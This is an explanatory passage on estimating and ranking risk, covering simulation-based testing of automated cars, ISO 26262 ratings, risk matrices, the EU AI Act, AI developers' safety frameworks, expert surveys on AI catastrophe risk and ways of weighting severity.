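To estimate expected harm instead of the failure probability, the tester multiplies each term in the sum by the severity of that collision. The best q also changes. For the failure probability, the tester would ideally sample each failure in proportion to its probability, so 90 per cent of the runs would go to D. For expected deaths, the tester would sample in proportion to severity times probability, so A would get 70 per cent of the runs, B 28 per cent, D 1.4 per cent and C less than 0.01 per cent.

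In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar (2025) raises a related objection, that importance sampling gives figures for only one type of failure, such as collisions. The formula works for any outcome, but a q designed for collisions may produce very few severe collisions. Gyllenhammar makes the same objection to subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it might estimate how often the gap falls below three metres, then how often it falls below two in those cases, and so on. Six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give an overall probability of one in a million.

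### A high failure rate is not a high risk

In theory, the best q for estimating a failure probability produces only failures, in the same proportions as they would really occur. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tried to approximate this q for a car turning left at a T-junction. The other cars followed the probabilities from the earlier left-turn example.

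Their method first calculates v, the probability of an eventual collision, for every situation. It is 1 once the cars have collided and 0 once the run has ended safely. At any earlier moment, v is the average of its values in the possible next situations, weighted by their probabilities, so the program can work backwards from the collisions. It then simulates each action with probability

p(action) × v(next situation) / v(current situation)

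Suppose another car accelerates hard with probability 0.001 and otherwise drives normally. If the eventual chance of a collision is 0.5 after hard acceleration and 0.001 after normal driving, the current v is about 0.0015. The program will then choose hard acceleration 33 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent.

Corso and colleagues compared this method with three others: plain sampling, which used the true probabilities; uniform sampling, which chose every action equally often; and the cross-entropy method, which gradually adjusted the probabilities towards those that produced failures. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average log-likelihood of the other cars' actions in those collisions. A log-likelihood closer to zero means more ordinary driving.

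| Method | Two cars: failure rate | Two cars: log-likelihood | Five cars: failure rate | Five cars: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

Uniform sampling found more failures than plain sampling, but those failures required very strange driving. The new method found far more failures, and the other cars behaved almost normally in them. It is clearly the best of the four methods for finding plausible failures to study.

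Only plain sampling directly estimates how often the car would crash under the behaviour model. By that estimate, the two-car scenario is about seven times as dangerous as the five-car one. Dynamic programming's failure rate is higher in the five-car scenario, but without the weights p/q, that rate measures how good the search is at causing crashes rather than how likely they are. The same caution applies to Delecki and colleagues' crosswalk results, where a sampler that used the simulator's gradients to steer towards collisions produced failures in 78 per cent of runs, compared with 0.05 per cent for plain sampling.

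Corso and colleagues left a precise estimate of the failure probability to later work. Even with weights, their five-car results could not give a complete estimate, because the researchers let only one of the other cars depart from normal behaviour at each time step. This cut the number of combinations from 2,401 to 28, but it also made q zero for any crash that requires two drivers to depart from normal behaviour at the same time.

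### From simulated crashes to injuries per hour

A failure probability per encounter becomes a risk only when the tester knows how often the encounter happens. De Gelder and colleagues define the risk of a category of scenarios, such as other cars cutting in, as

risk = exposure × average probability of injury per encounter

They measure exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour, counted from recorded driving. They use the same recordings to estimate how the speeds and distances vary. They then simulate the car's response and estimate the probability of injury by importance sampling.

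Their method also isolates the effect of a human driver who can take over. They simulate each category with and without this driver and divide the first injury probability by the second. They call the ratio controllability, although a value of 1 means the driver cannot help at all. Suppose cars cut in twice an hour, the system alone would cause an injury in 1 of 100,000 cut-ins, and the driver prevents 99 per cent of these injuries. The risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or one injury in 5 million hours.

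A tester can add the risks of different categories if the categories do not overlap. If another car cuts in and then brakes, the encounter may belong to both "cut-in" and "leading vehicle decelerating", and a simple sum would count it twice. The tester can subtract the risk that was counted twice or keep the sum as an upper limit.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that exposure depends on the car under test. De Gelder and colleagues counted encounters in cars driven by experienced people. An automated car that leaves longer gaps might lead more drivers to cut in, so its exposure could be higher. It might also have more time to react to each cut-in, so total risk could rise or fall.

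The probabilities of the rarest encounters are a larger source of error. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) estimates a collision probability from 2,916 recorded cut-ins, treating all collisions as equally severe. It models the speeds and distances in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a bell curve around every recorded cut-in and averages the curves. Normalizing flows start with one bell-shaped distribution and train a neural network to reshape it until it fits the recordings.

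With the same recordings and the same simulated driver, the estimate from kernel density estimation was about 40 times higher. Collisions occur in the most extreme cut-ins, where there are few recordings, and the bell curves spread some probability beyond those recordings. Normalizing flows fitted the recordings better overall. For the extreme recordings, kernel density estimation fitted better with less than half the data, and the two methods were about equal with more. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

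More simulation would not close the gap between the models, because random sampling error was already small compared with that gap. An error as large as the gap in the probability of B, the run from behind a parked van, would be more than enough to put B ahead of A.

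## Rating risks in safety standards and AI law

When there is too little data to estimate a probability reliably, assessors often sort risks into broad classes and look up a rating in a table. To assign the classes, they need to make only rough judgements, such as whether a situation comes up on almost every drive or a few times a year.

### The car standard ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for preventing dangerous faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers pair each fault with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone, then choose a class for each of three factors: severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is how well the driver or anyone else involved can avoid the harm once the fault has occurred. The main classes are roughly as follows.

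| Class number | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

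Together, the three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing. A hazard that rates below A is classed as QM, for "quality management", meaning the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Loss of braking on all wheels typically rates D, loss of headlights B, and loss of tail lights A.

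Suppose the brakes fail as a car approaches a crosswalk with someone on it. The accident could be fatal, so the severity class is S3. The ratings for S3 hazards are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

In a town, drivers meet pedestrians at crossings on almost every drive, so the exposure class is E4. If the car has no driver and the pedestrian has no time to get out of the way, the controllability class is C3 and the rating is D. If at least 99 per cent of drivers could stop the car some other way, the rating would be B. A hazard as deadly and uncontrollable as the one rated D would be rated only A if most drivers met the situation less than once a year.

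Adding the three class numbers reproduces the standard's whole table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The addition works much like adding logarithms, because each step in exposure or controllability is very roughly a factor of ten. For example, the standard also defines exposure by share of driving time, with E2 below 1 per cent, E3 from 1 to 10 per cent and E4 above that. The rating therefore resembles the weighted score with w = 1, which ranks by expected harm, but only loosely, because the severity classes have no fixed ratio. The table gives a death the same rating as a severe but survivable injury in a situation about ten times as common, and many people would think a death much more than ten times as bad as such an injury.

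Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the system fails. People are on the crosswalk just as often whether the brakes are good or bad. Choosing E1 because brakes hardly ever fail would be circular, since they hardly ever fail because manufacturers develop them carefully, and the rating determines how carefully they do so. The failure rate becomes a target after the rating is set. For random hardware faults, the standard suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ at levels B and C.

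The exposure class also depends on how narrowly the engineer describes the situation. Suppose driving near pedestrians takes up 12 per cent of driving time, which puts it in E4. If the engineer divides it into 15 equally common situations, by weather, light and type of crossing, each takes up 0.8 per cent and falls into E2. The rating of an uncontrollable fatal hazard then drops from D to B in all 15, although the car and the streets are the same. ISO 26262 forbids engineers to lower a rating in this way.

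The standard covers only faults. A car that works as designed but ignores people on the kerb, like the one in the crosswalk simulations, falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix uses only two scales, likelihood and severity, and gives a rating to each combination. The US Department of Defense included one in a 1984 safety standard, and organisations now use them in fields from aviation to cybersecurity. The following matrix would suit the crosswalk, though its boundaries are invented. Likelihood is the scenario's probability per approach, and severity is the chance of death if it occurs.

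| Likelihood | Minor (below 0.01) | Serious (0.01 to 0.1) | Critical (0.1 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10⁻⁶ or more) | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶) | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare (below 10⁻⁸) | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix looks reasonable, but it ranks the four crosswalk scenarios badly.

| Scenario | Cell | Rating | Expected deaths per billion approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
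| A: steady walk off the kerb | Occasional, serious | Medium | 5 |
| B: run from behind a van | Occasional, critical | High | 2 |
| C: last-moment leap | Rare, critical | Medium | 0.0005 |
| D: brush with a slow car | Frequent, minor | Medium | 0.1 |

B ranks above A, although A causes two and a half times as many expected deaths. A and C have the same rating, although A causes 10,000 times as many expected deaths as C. A larger reversal is possible. A scenario with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and a 0.9 per cent chance of death would rate low but cause 8.1 expected deaths per billion approaches, about four times as many as B, which rates high.

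In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox analysed such errors and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 per cent. In many of the other pairs, both risks get the same rating even though one is much larger than the other, as with A and C.

The errors are worst when the more likely risks are the less severe ones, as in the four crosswalk scenarios. Cox warns that a matrix can then be "worse than useless". Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and rates a risk low if it falls in the lower half of both scales and medium if it falls in the upper half of only one. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 rates low and has a product of 0.14, while a risk with values of 0.7 and 0.05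 rates medium and has a product of only 0.035. No medium risk in this example has a larger product than any low one, so always dealing with the medium risk first would be worse than choosing by coin toss.

Cox also objects that the ratings are a poor guide to spending because they leave out what each remedy costs and how much it achieves. If fixing D cost a hundredth as much as fixing A, it would prevent twice as many deaths for the same money, even though A and D are both rated medium.

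His last objection is that different people can reasonably rate the same risk differently. The pedestrian in scenario A survives 95 per cent of the time. An assessor who rates the usual outcome might call the severity minor, while one who rates the worst plausible outcome would call it critical, so A's risk could be rated low or high. Ratings also depend on where each category begins. If "critical" began at 0.25 instead of 0.1, B would move down to "serious" and all four scenarios would rate medium.

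### When a matrix is good enough

Defenders of matrices usually say that people use them when they cannot estimate the probability or the severity precisely. A matrix also puts all the risks on one page, where managers and engineers can see what they disagree about. In a first sorting of several hundred hazards, it may not matter much that A and B are in the wrong order. Cox himself recommends using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them.

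This defence is strongest when the classes are defined only in words. An assessor who can place a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ has already given a rough number and could multiply it by an equally rough estimate of severity.

Better-designed classes also reduce the error. Suppose every class on both scales covers exactly a factor of ten, and the rating is the sum of the two class numbers. Risks with the same rating can then differ by a factor of up to 100. A risk can still rank one step above a larger one, but only if the larger one is less than ten times as big. Risks two or more steps apart are always in the right order. With such classes, A and B would tie for first place, D would be one step below them and C four steps below. This method requires that no class be open-ended, like "below 10⁻⁸", which would group a one-in-a-trillion leap with accidents thousands of times more likely.

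Some organisations multiply the class numbers instead, which introduces a new error. If each class is ten times the one below it, a risk in class 1 for likelihood and class 5 for severity has about the same expected harm as one in class 3 for both. Adding gives both risks a score of 6, but multiplying gives the first 5 and the second 9.

Users should also write the severity and probability estimates beside the rating and check whether a plausible change in either would move the risk to another cell. They should rate the usual and the worst outcome separately. But they cannot calculate total risk from the ratings, because a matrix has no rule for adding up 100,000 scenarios that each rate low.

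### The unit problem in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act also sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits some, imposes requirements on a high-risk group and leaves most of the rest unregulated. Like Guide 51, it defines risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. But in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no method for calculating risk in either the impact assessment for the Act or the European Commission's later guidelines.

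Their analysis, from August 2026, shows that the probability of harm depends on which event the assessor chooses. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher because it accumulates over people and time. If each interaction causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful interaction in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if a chatbot causes serious harm in 1 of 10 million interactions, and each of its 10 million users has 1,000 interactions a year, the expected number of seriously harmful interactions is 1,000 a year, and at least one is almost certain.

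| Unit (invented figures) | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|
| One interaction | 1 in 10 million |
| One person over a year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All users over a year | Practically certain, with about 1,000 cases expected |

The same chatbot could therefore be rated at either end of a scale from "rare" to "certain". The figure for one person is also only an average. If all the harm fell on the most vulnerable 1 per cent of users, each of them would face a risk of about 1 in 100 a year.

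Stating the expected number of cases per year avoids much of the confusion, but it works less well for small harms that build up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. An assessor who rates one post at a time will find almost no harm, so the right unit to assess is probably one person over months or years.

The choice matters because the Act leaves some of the assessment to the companies it regulates. The provider of a system with a listed high-risk use can argue that the system poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk classification. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives the lowest rating. A company could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. That estimate would be unjustified, because under the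 3/n rule even 1,000 interactions without harm are compatible with a probability of about 3 in 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

Severity raises a similar difficulty, because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The Commission said it could not quantify effects on these rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes award money for violations of them, and an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with a right. This avoids putting a price on free speech, but a ranking, like a matrix, does not show how much worse one harm is than another.

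They also argue that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator considers probability only for systems whose possible harm is severe enough. Screening by severity first can give a different result from screening by probability first. In the crosswalk example, an assessor who first discarded scenarios with less than a 0.1 chance of death would keep B and C and never examine A, while one who first discarded scenarios less likely than 10⁻⁷ would keep A and D.

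Their main evidence is that the Act bans some practices, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places, without considering how likely harm is. But scanning a crowd's faces interferes with people's privacy every time, so the legislators may have left probability out because harm was almost certain. The high-risk category supports the argument better, since it starts from a list of uses with severe possible effects and lets providers argue afterwards that the risk is small in their case.

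The Act's ratings also depend on a system's purpose. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion is the same in those cases. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act balances risk against a system's benefits and the costs of regulating it, so a rating depends on more than probability and severity.

### The code of practice

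Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act concerning "systemic" risks, which come from capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the code, sets out a four-step process. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must also describe and justify its criteria for acceptability, including a set of risk tiers.

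As part of the analysis, developers estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Validaitor, a company that sells AI compliance services, says they can present the estimates in formats such as risk matrices or probability distributions. A developer that chooses a matrix could therefore make all the errors Cox describes. With a distribution, a regulator could at least see how likely the developer thinks the worst outcomes are.

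### What developers' own frameworks rank

Many developers also publish frameworks that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was whether the developer gives each of its risk models a severity and a probability, publishes them, and works first on those that are both severe and probable. A risk model here is an account of how a danger could lead to harm, much like a scenario. The scores on this criterion were:

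| Score | Developers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Cohere |
| 50% | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| 0% | Magic, Naver |

Cohere did best because it says it assesses the likelihood and severity of potential harms, and it rates various harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. But neither company applies its ratings to specific risk models, and Stelling and colleagues found no developer that publishes such scores.

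They also found no developer that states its maximum acceptable risk as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not make clear what probability it would accept. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition describes a hazard rather than a risk. An outsider could not use it to check whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient.

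The scores measure what companies have written down. A company may rank its risks carefully in private, or publish a good method and not follow it. Cohere came first on this criterion but last overall, with 8 per cent. The scoring also requires judgement, and some of the documents are out of date. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

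### Asking 272 experts

When data are scarce and companies publish no estimates, researchers can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 people from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

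The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, but judged severity only for those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" included up to 99 casualties, "severe" up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

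The following table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic.

| Risk | Average severity, no added precautions | Chance of catastrophe, no added precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
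| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no precautions were added. With practical precautions, they put five risks above 10 per cent and none below 5 per cent. They considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models.

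Asking for a distribution was a good choice, because the average severity hides important differences. The first three risks in the table have the same average, but the chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower for competitive dynamics than for the other two. In principle, risks with the same average could differ much more. A risk that is certain to be "substantial" averages 3, and so does one with equal chances of being negligible or catastrophic, although the second could kill at least half a million people on average. The average treats each level as one step worse than the last, but the number of deaths rises by factors of thousands.

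The levels also combine very different harms. The US Department of Transportation recommended a value of $9.4 million per expected death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $9.4 trillion, 94 times the financial threshold for a catastrophe. An expert who gave a risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

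Saeri and colleagues present the percentages as the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they were forecasting much larger catastrophes, in one case more than 800 million deaths.

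The ranking of the risks also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose its top three concerns from all 24 risks.

Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated, so combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake. At 10 per cent each, that calculation would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, a figure they did not ask the panel to estimate. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

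## When severity should count for more than expected harm

Ratings and expert surveys do not settle whether a catastrophe should count for more than its expected harm. Suppose one accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Each comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a regulator who ranks by expected harm would have no preference between eliminating one or the other. Many regulators would choose to eliminate the larger one. They might think a large loss is worse than its death toll alone suggests, or distrust the figure of 1 in a million. They might also worry that somebody could cause the disaster on purpose, or believe that nobody knows its probability.

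### Limits that tighten faster than deaths rise

Regulators of industrial plants and flood defences often use an FN curve, a version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. For each number of deaths N, it gives the yearly probability F of an accident that kills at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit line that the curve should not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, describes the line by its value at one death, C, and its slope, α. The limit is then

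F ≤ C / N^α

With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with α = 2 it must be 100 times rarer. *Flood risk evaluation*, another textbook chapter, calls the line with α = 1 risk neutral and the line with α = 2 risk averse. It gives the Dutch criterion for an industrial installation, where C is 1 in 1,000, as an example of a risk-averse line.

Under the Dutch criterion, an accident that kills one person is just acceptable at a probability of 1 in 1,000. An accident that kills 1,000 people is acceptable only at 1 in a billion or less, so the one with a probability of 1 in a million is 1,000 times over the limit. With α = 1, both accidents would be exactly at the limit. In the earlier weighted score, α = 2 corresponds to w = 0.5.

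F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a similar curve for reactors in 1967. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent his curve to make large accidents even rarer.

One objection to giving severity extra weight is that each victim of a large accident loses no more than the victim of a small one. With α = 2, a regulator treats a 1 in a billion chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death, although the second has 1,000 times the expected harm. If both risks cost the same to eliminate, a regulator who eliminated the first would save, in expectation, only a thousandth as many lives as one who eliminated the second.

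A death toll can leave out much of the harm. A large accident may overwhelm the hospitals, empty a town or bankrupt the company that should compensate the victims. It also gives nobody a chance to learn from the first deaths in time to prevent the rest. If a defect in a car's software kills people one at a time, engineers can correct it after the first few deaths, but not if all the deaths happen on one day. If humans went extinct, the loss would include every future generation.

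These are good reasons to raise the severity figure. Once the analyst raises it, expected harm already includes them, and a steeper limit line would count them twice. The steeper line is easier to defend when nobody can quantify the additional harm. A steeper line makes little difference for an ordinary crosswalk accident, which rarely kills more than one person, but it could matter for a faulty software update that reaches a million cars overnight.

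### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose one car design would kill ten people every year. Another would kill nobody in 98 years out of 100 and 500 people in each of the other two. Both average ten deaths a year. In the worst 5 per cent of years, the first design still averages ten. The second design's worst five years in 100 include two with 500 deaths and three with none, so its average is 1,000 / 5, or 200.

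The result depends on the share of cases in the average. At 100 per cent, the measure equals expected harm, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible loss. For the two accidents at the start of this section, the average number of deaths is:

| Share of years in the average | One death at 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 deaths at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
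| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |

The measure distinguishes between the two accidents only when the share is smaller than 1 in 1,000, the probability of the more likely one. At 5 per cent, the measure equals the expected harm multiplied by 20. An analyst who applies the usual "worst few per cent" to very rare catastrophes therefore gives them no extra weight.

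Using a smaller share requires many more simulations, and behaviour models are often least accurate for such extreme cases. The measure also barely reflects ordinary harm. If the second design killed five people in each of its 98 good years, its expected deaths would rise by almost half, from 10 to 14.9 a year, but the average for the worst 5 per cent would rise only from 200 to 203. Conditional value at risk is therefore safer as an additional limit than as a replacement for expected harm.

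### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Both measures take the probabilities as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is a mistake when the probabilities are tiny. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

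P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under 1 in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9 per cent of that total.

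A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flaws are more common than retractions, because many don't warrant one, but an important safety report may get more checking than an ordinary paper.

The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

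Safety reports on particle colliders have had flaws too. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere.

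Part of the case for the collider's safety was that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. After correcting for this flaw, they still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

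The result therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what that probability is. If it were 1 in a million in the first example instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 2 in a billion. The formula is more useful for showing that an estimate is too low to believe than for replacing it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument to courts, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on such risks. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake in the argument behind such a figure could easily matter more than the figure itself.

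An estimate of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, which answers critics who object that a flaw could just as well make the true probability lower. Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments reduce the doubt about flaws, in reply to the objection that it can never go away because no argument is certain. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total in the first example falls to about 2 in a billion.

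The formula changes the probability but not the weight given to severity, so an analyst can still rank scenarios by expected harm. The order often stays the same. In the crosswalk example, the wider bell curve would make scenario C, the last-moment leap, about 80,000 times more likely. If the tester gives the wider curve a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, C's probability becomes about 80 times higher, but C still causes only 0.04 expected deaths per billion approaches, compared with 5 for A. The wider curve would need about a 1 in 8 chance of being right for C to match A.

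### Attackers who look for the worst case

Behaviour models describe people who want to avoid accidents, but an attacker looks for the weakest point, so the frequency of past accidents is a poor guide to the danger of an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) left sabotage out of its calculations. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues criticized much of the study but agreed with this omission, because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence.

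The difficulty is that the probability depends on the defence. Suppose a plant has three weaknesses:

| Weakness (invented figures) | Deaths if an attack succeeds | Chance of success | Expected deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 50% | 5 |

If these were three kinds of accident that started equally often, eliminating weakness 1 would cut total expected deaths by 54 per cent. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to weakness 2, so expected deaths per attempt fall by only 20 per cent. The defender has to deal with both weaknesses before the danger falls much. A stronger defence may also discourage attempts or send the attacker to another target, which changes the probability again.

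It helps to separate the number of attempts from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Testers can estimate the chance of success by trying to break in themselves, as they do when they test whether AI models can be misused. The number of attempts is much harder to predict because it can jump as soon as somebody publishes a weakness.

Attackers still have limited money, skill and time, and many do not want the deadliest outcome, so the defender should not assume an attacker who can do anything. Someone who stages a crosswalk accident to collect insurance money would much prefer scenario D, the brush with an almost stopped car, to the last-moment leap. Lewis and colleagues note that a saboteur could force a shutdown and expensive repairs at a nuclear plant much more easily than melt its core. Thick walls, backup cooling and other protections against accidents also make sabotage harder. A defender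 who prepares only for the most destructive attack imaginable may neglect one that many more people could carry out.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

When people cannot agree on even a rough probability, they can use a rule that decision theorists call maximin. They compare the worst outcome of each option, regardless of how likely it is, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

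Suppose a company wants to run its cars in a new city but has no data on how pedestrians there behave. It can use its ordinary braking setting or a more sensitive one, which protects pedestrians better but causes more rear-end collisions. The figures are invented and are in deaths per year.

| Setting | Pedestrians behave as elsewhere | Pedestrians run out more often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 20 |
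| Sensitive | 6 | 6 |

The worst outcome is 20 deaths a year with the ordinary setting and six with the sensitive one, so the rule chooses the sensitive setting. The company then knows there will be no more than six deaths a year, whichever way pedestrians behave. This guarantee is the rule's main attraction, and it does not rely on an invented probability.

However, the company may know more than it thinks. If p is the probability that pedestrians run out more often, the ordinary setting has 2 + 18p expected deaths, which is below six whenever p is less than about 22 per cent. The company only needs to know whether p is above or below that threshold. If p is 1 per cent, the rule leads to almost four more expected deaths a year.

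A more serious objection is that any imaginable catastrophe can decide the result. Suppose an engineer imagines a fault in the sensitive setting that makes every car brake at once and kills 500 people. The worst outcome of the sensitive setting is now 500 deaths, so the rule now selects the ordinary setting, even if the probability of the fault is 1 in a trillion. A colleague can reverse the choice by imagining a fault in the ordinary setting that kills 501.

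Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own argument. Critics worry that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. Someone who uses maximin can't give this reply, because it relies on probabilities. If the worst outcome of both actions is the end of the world, maximin can't choose between them.

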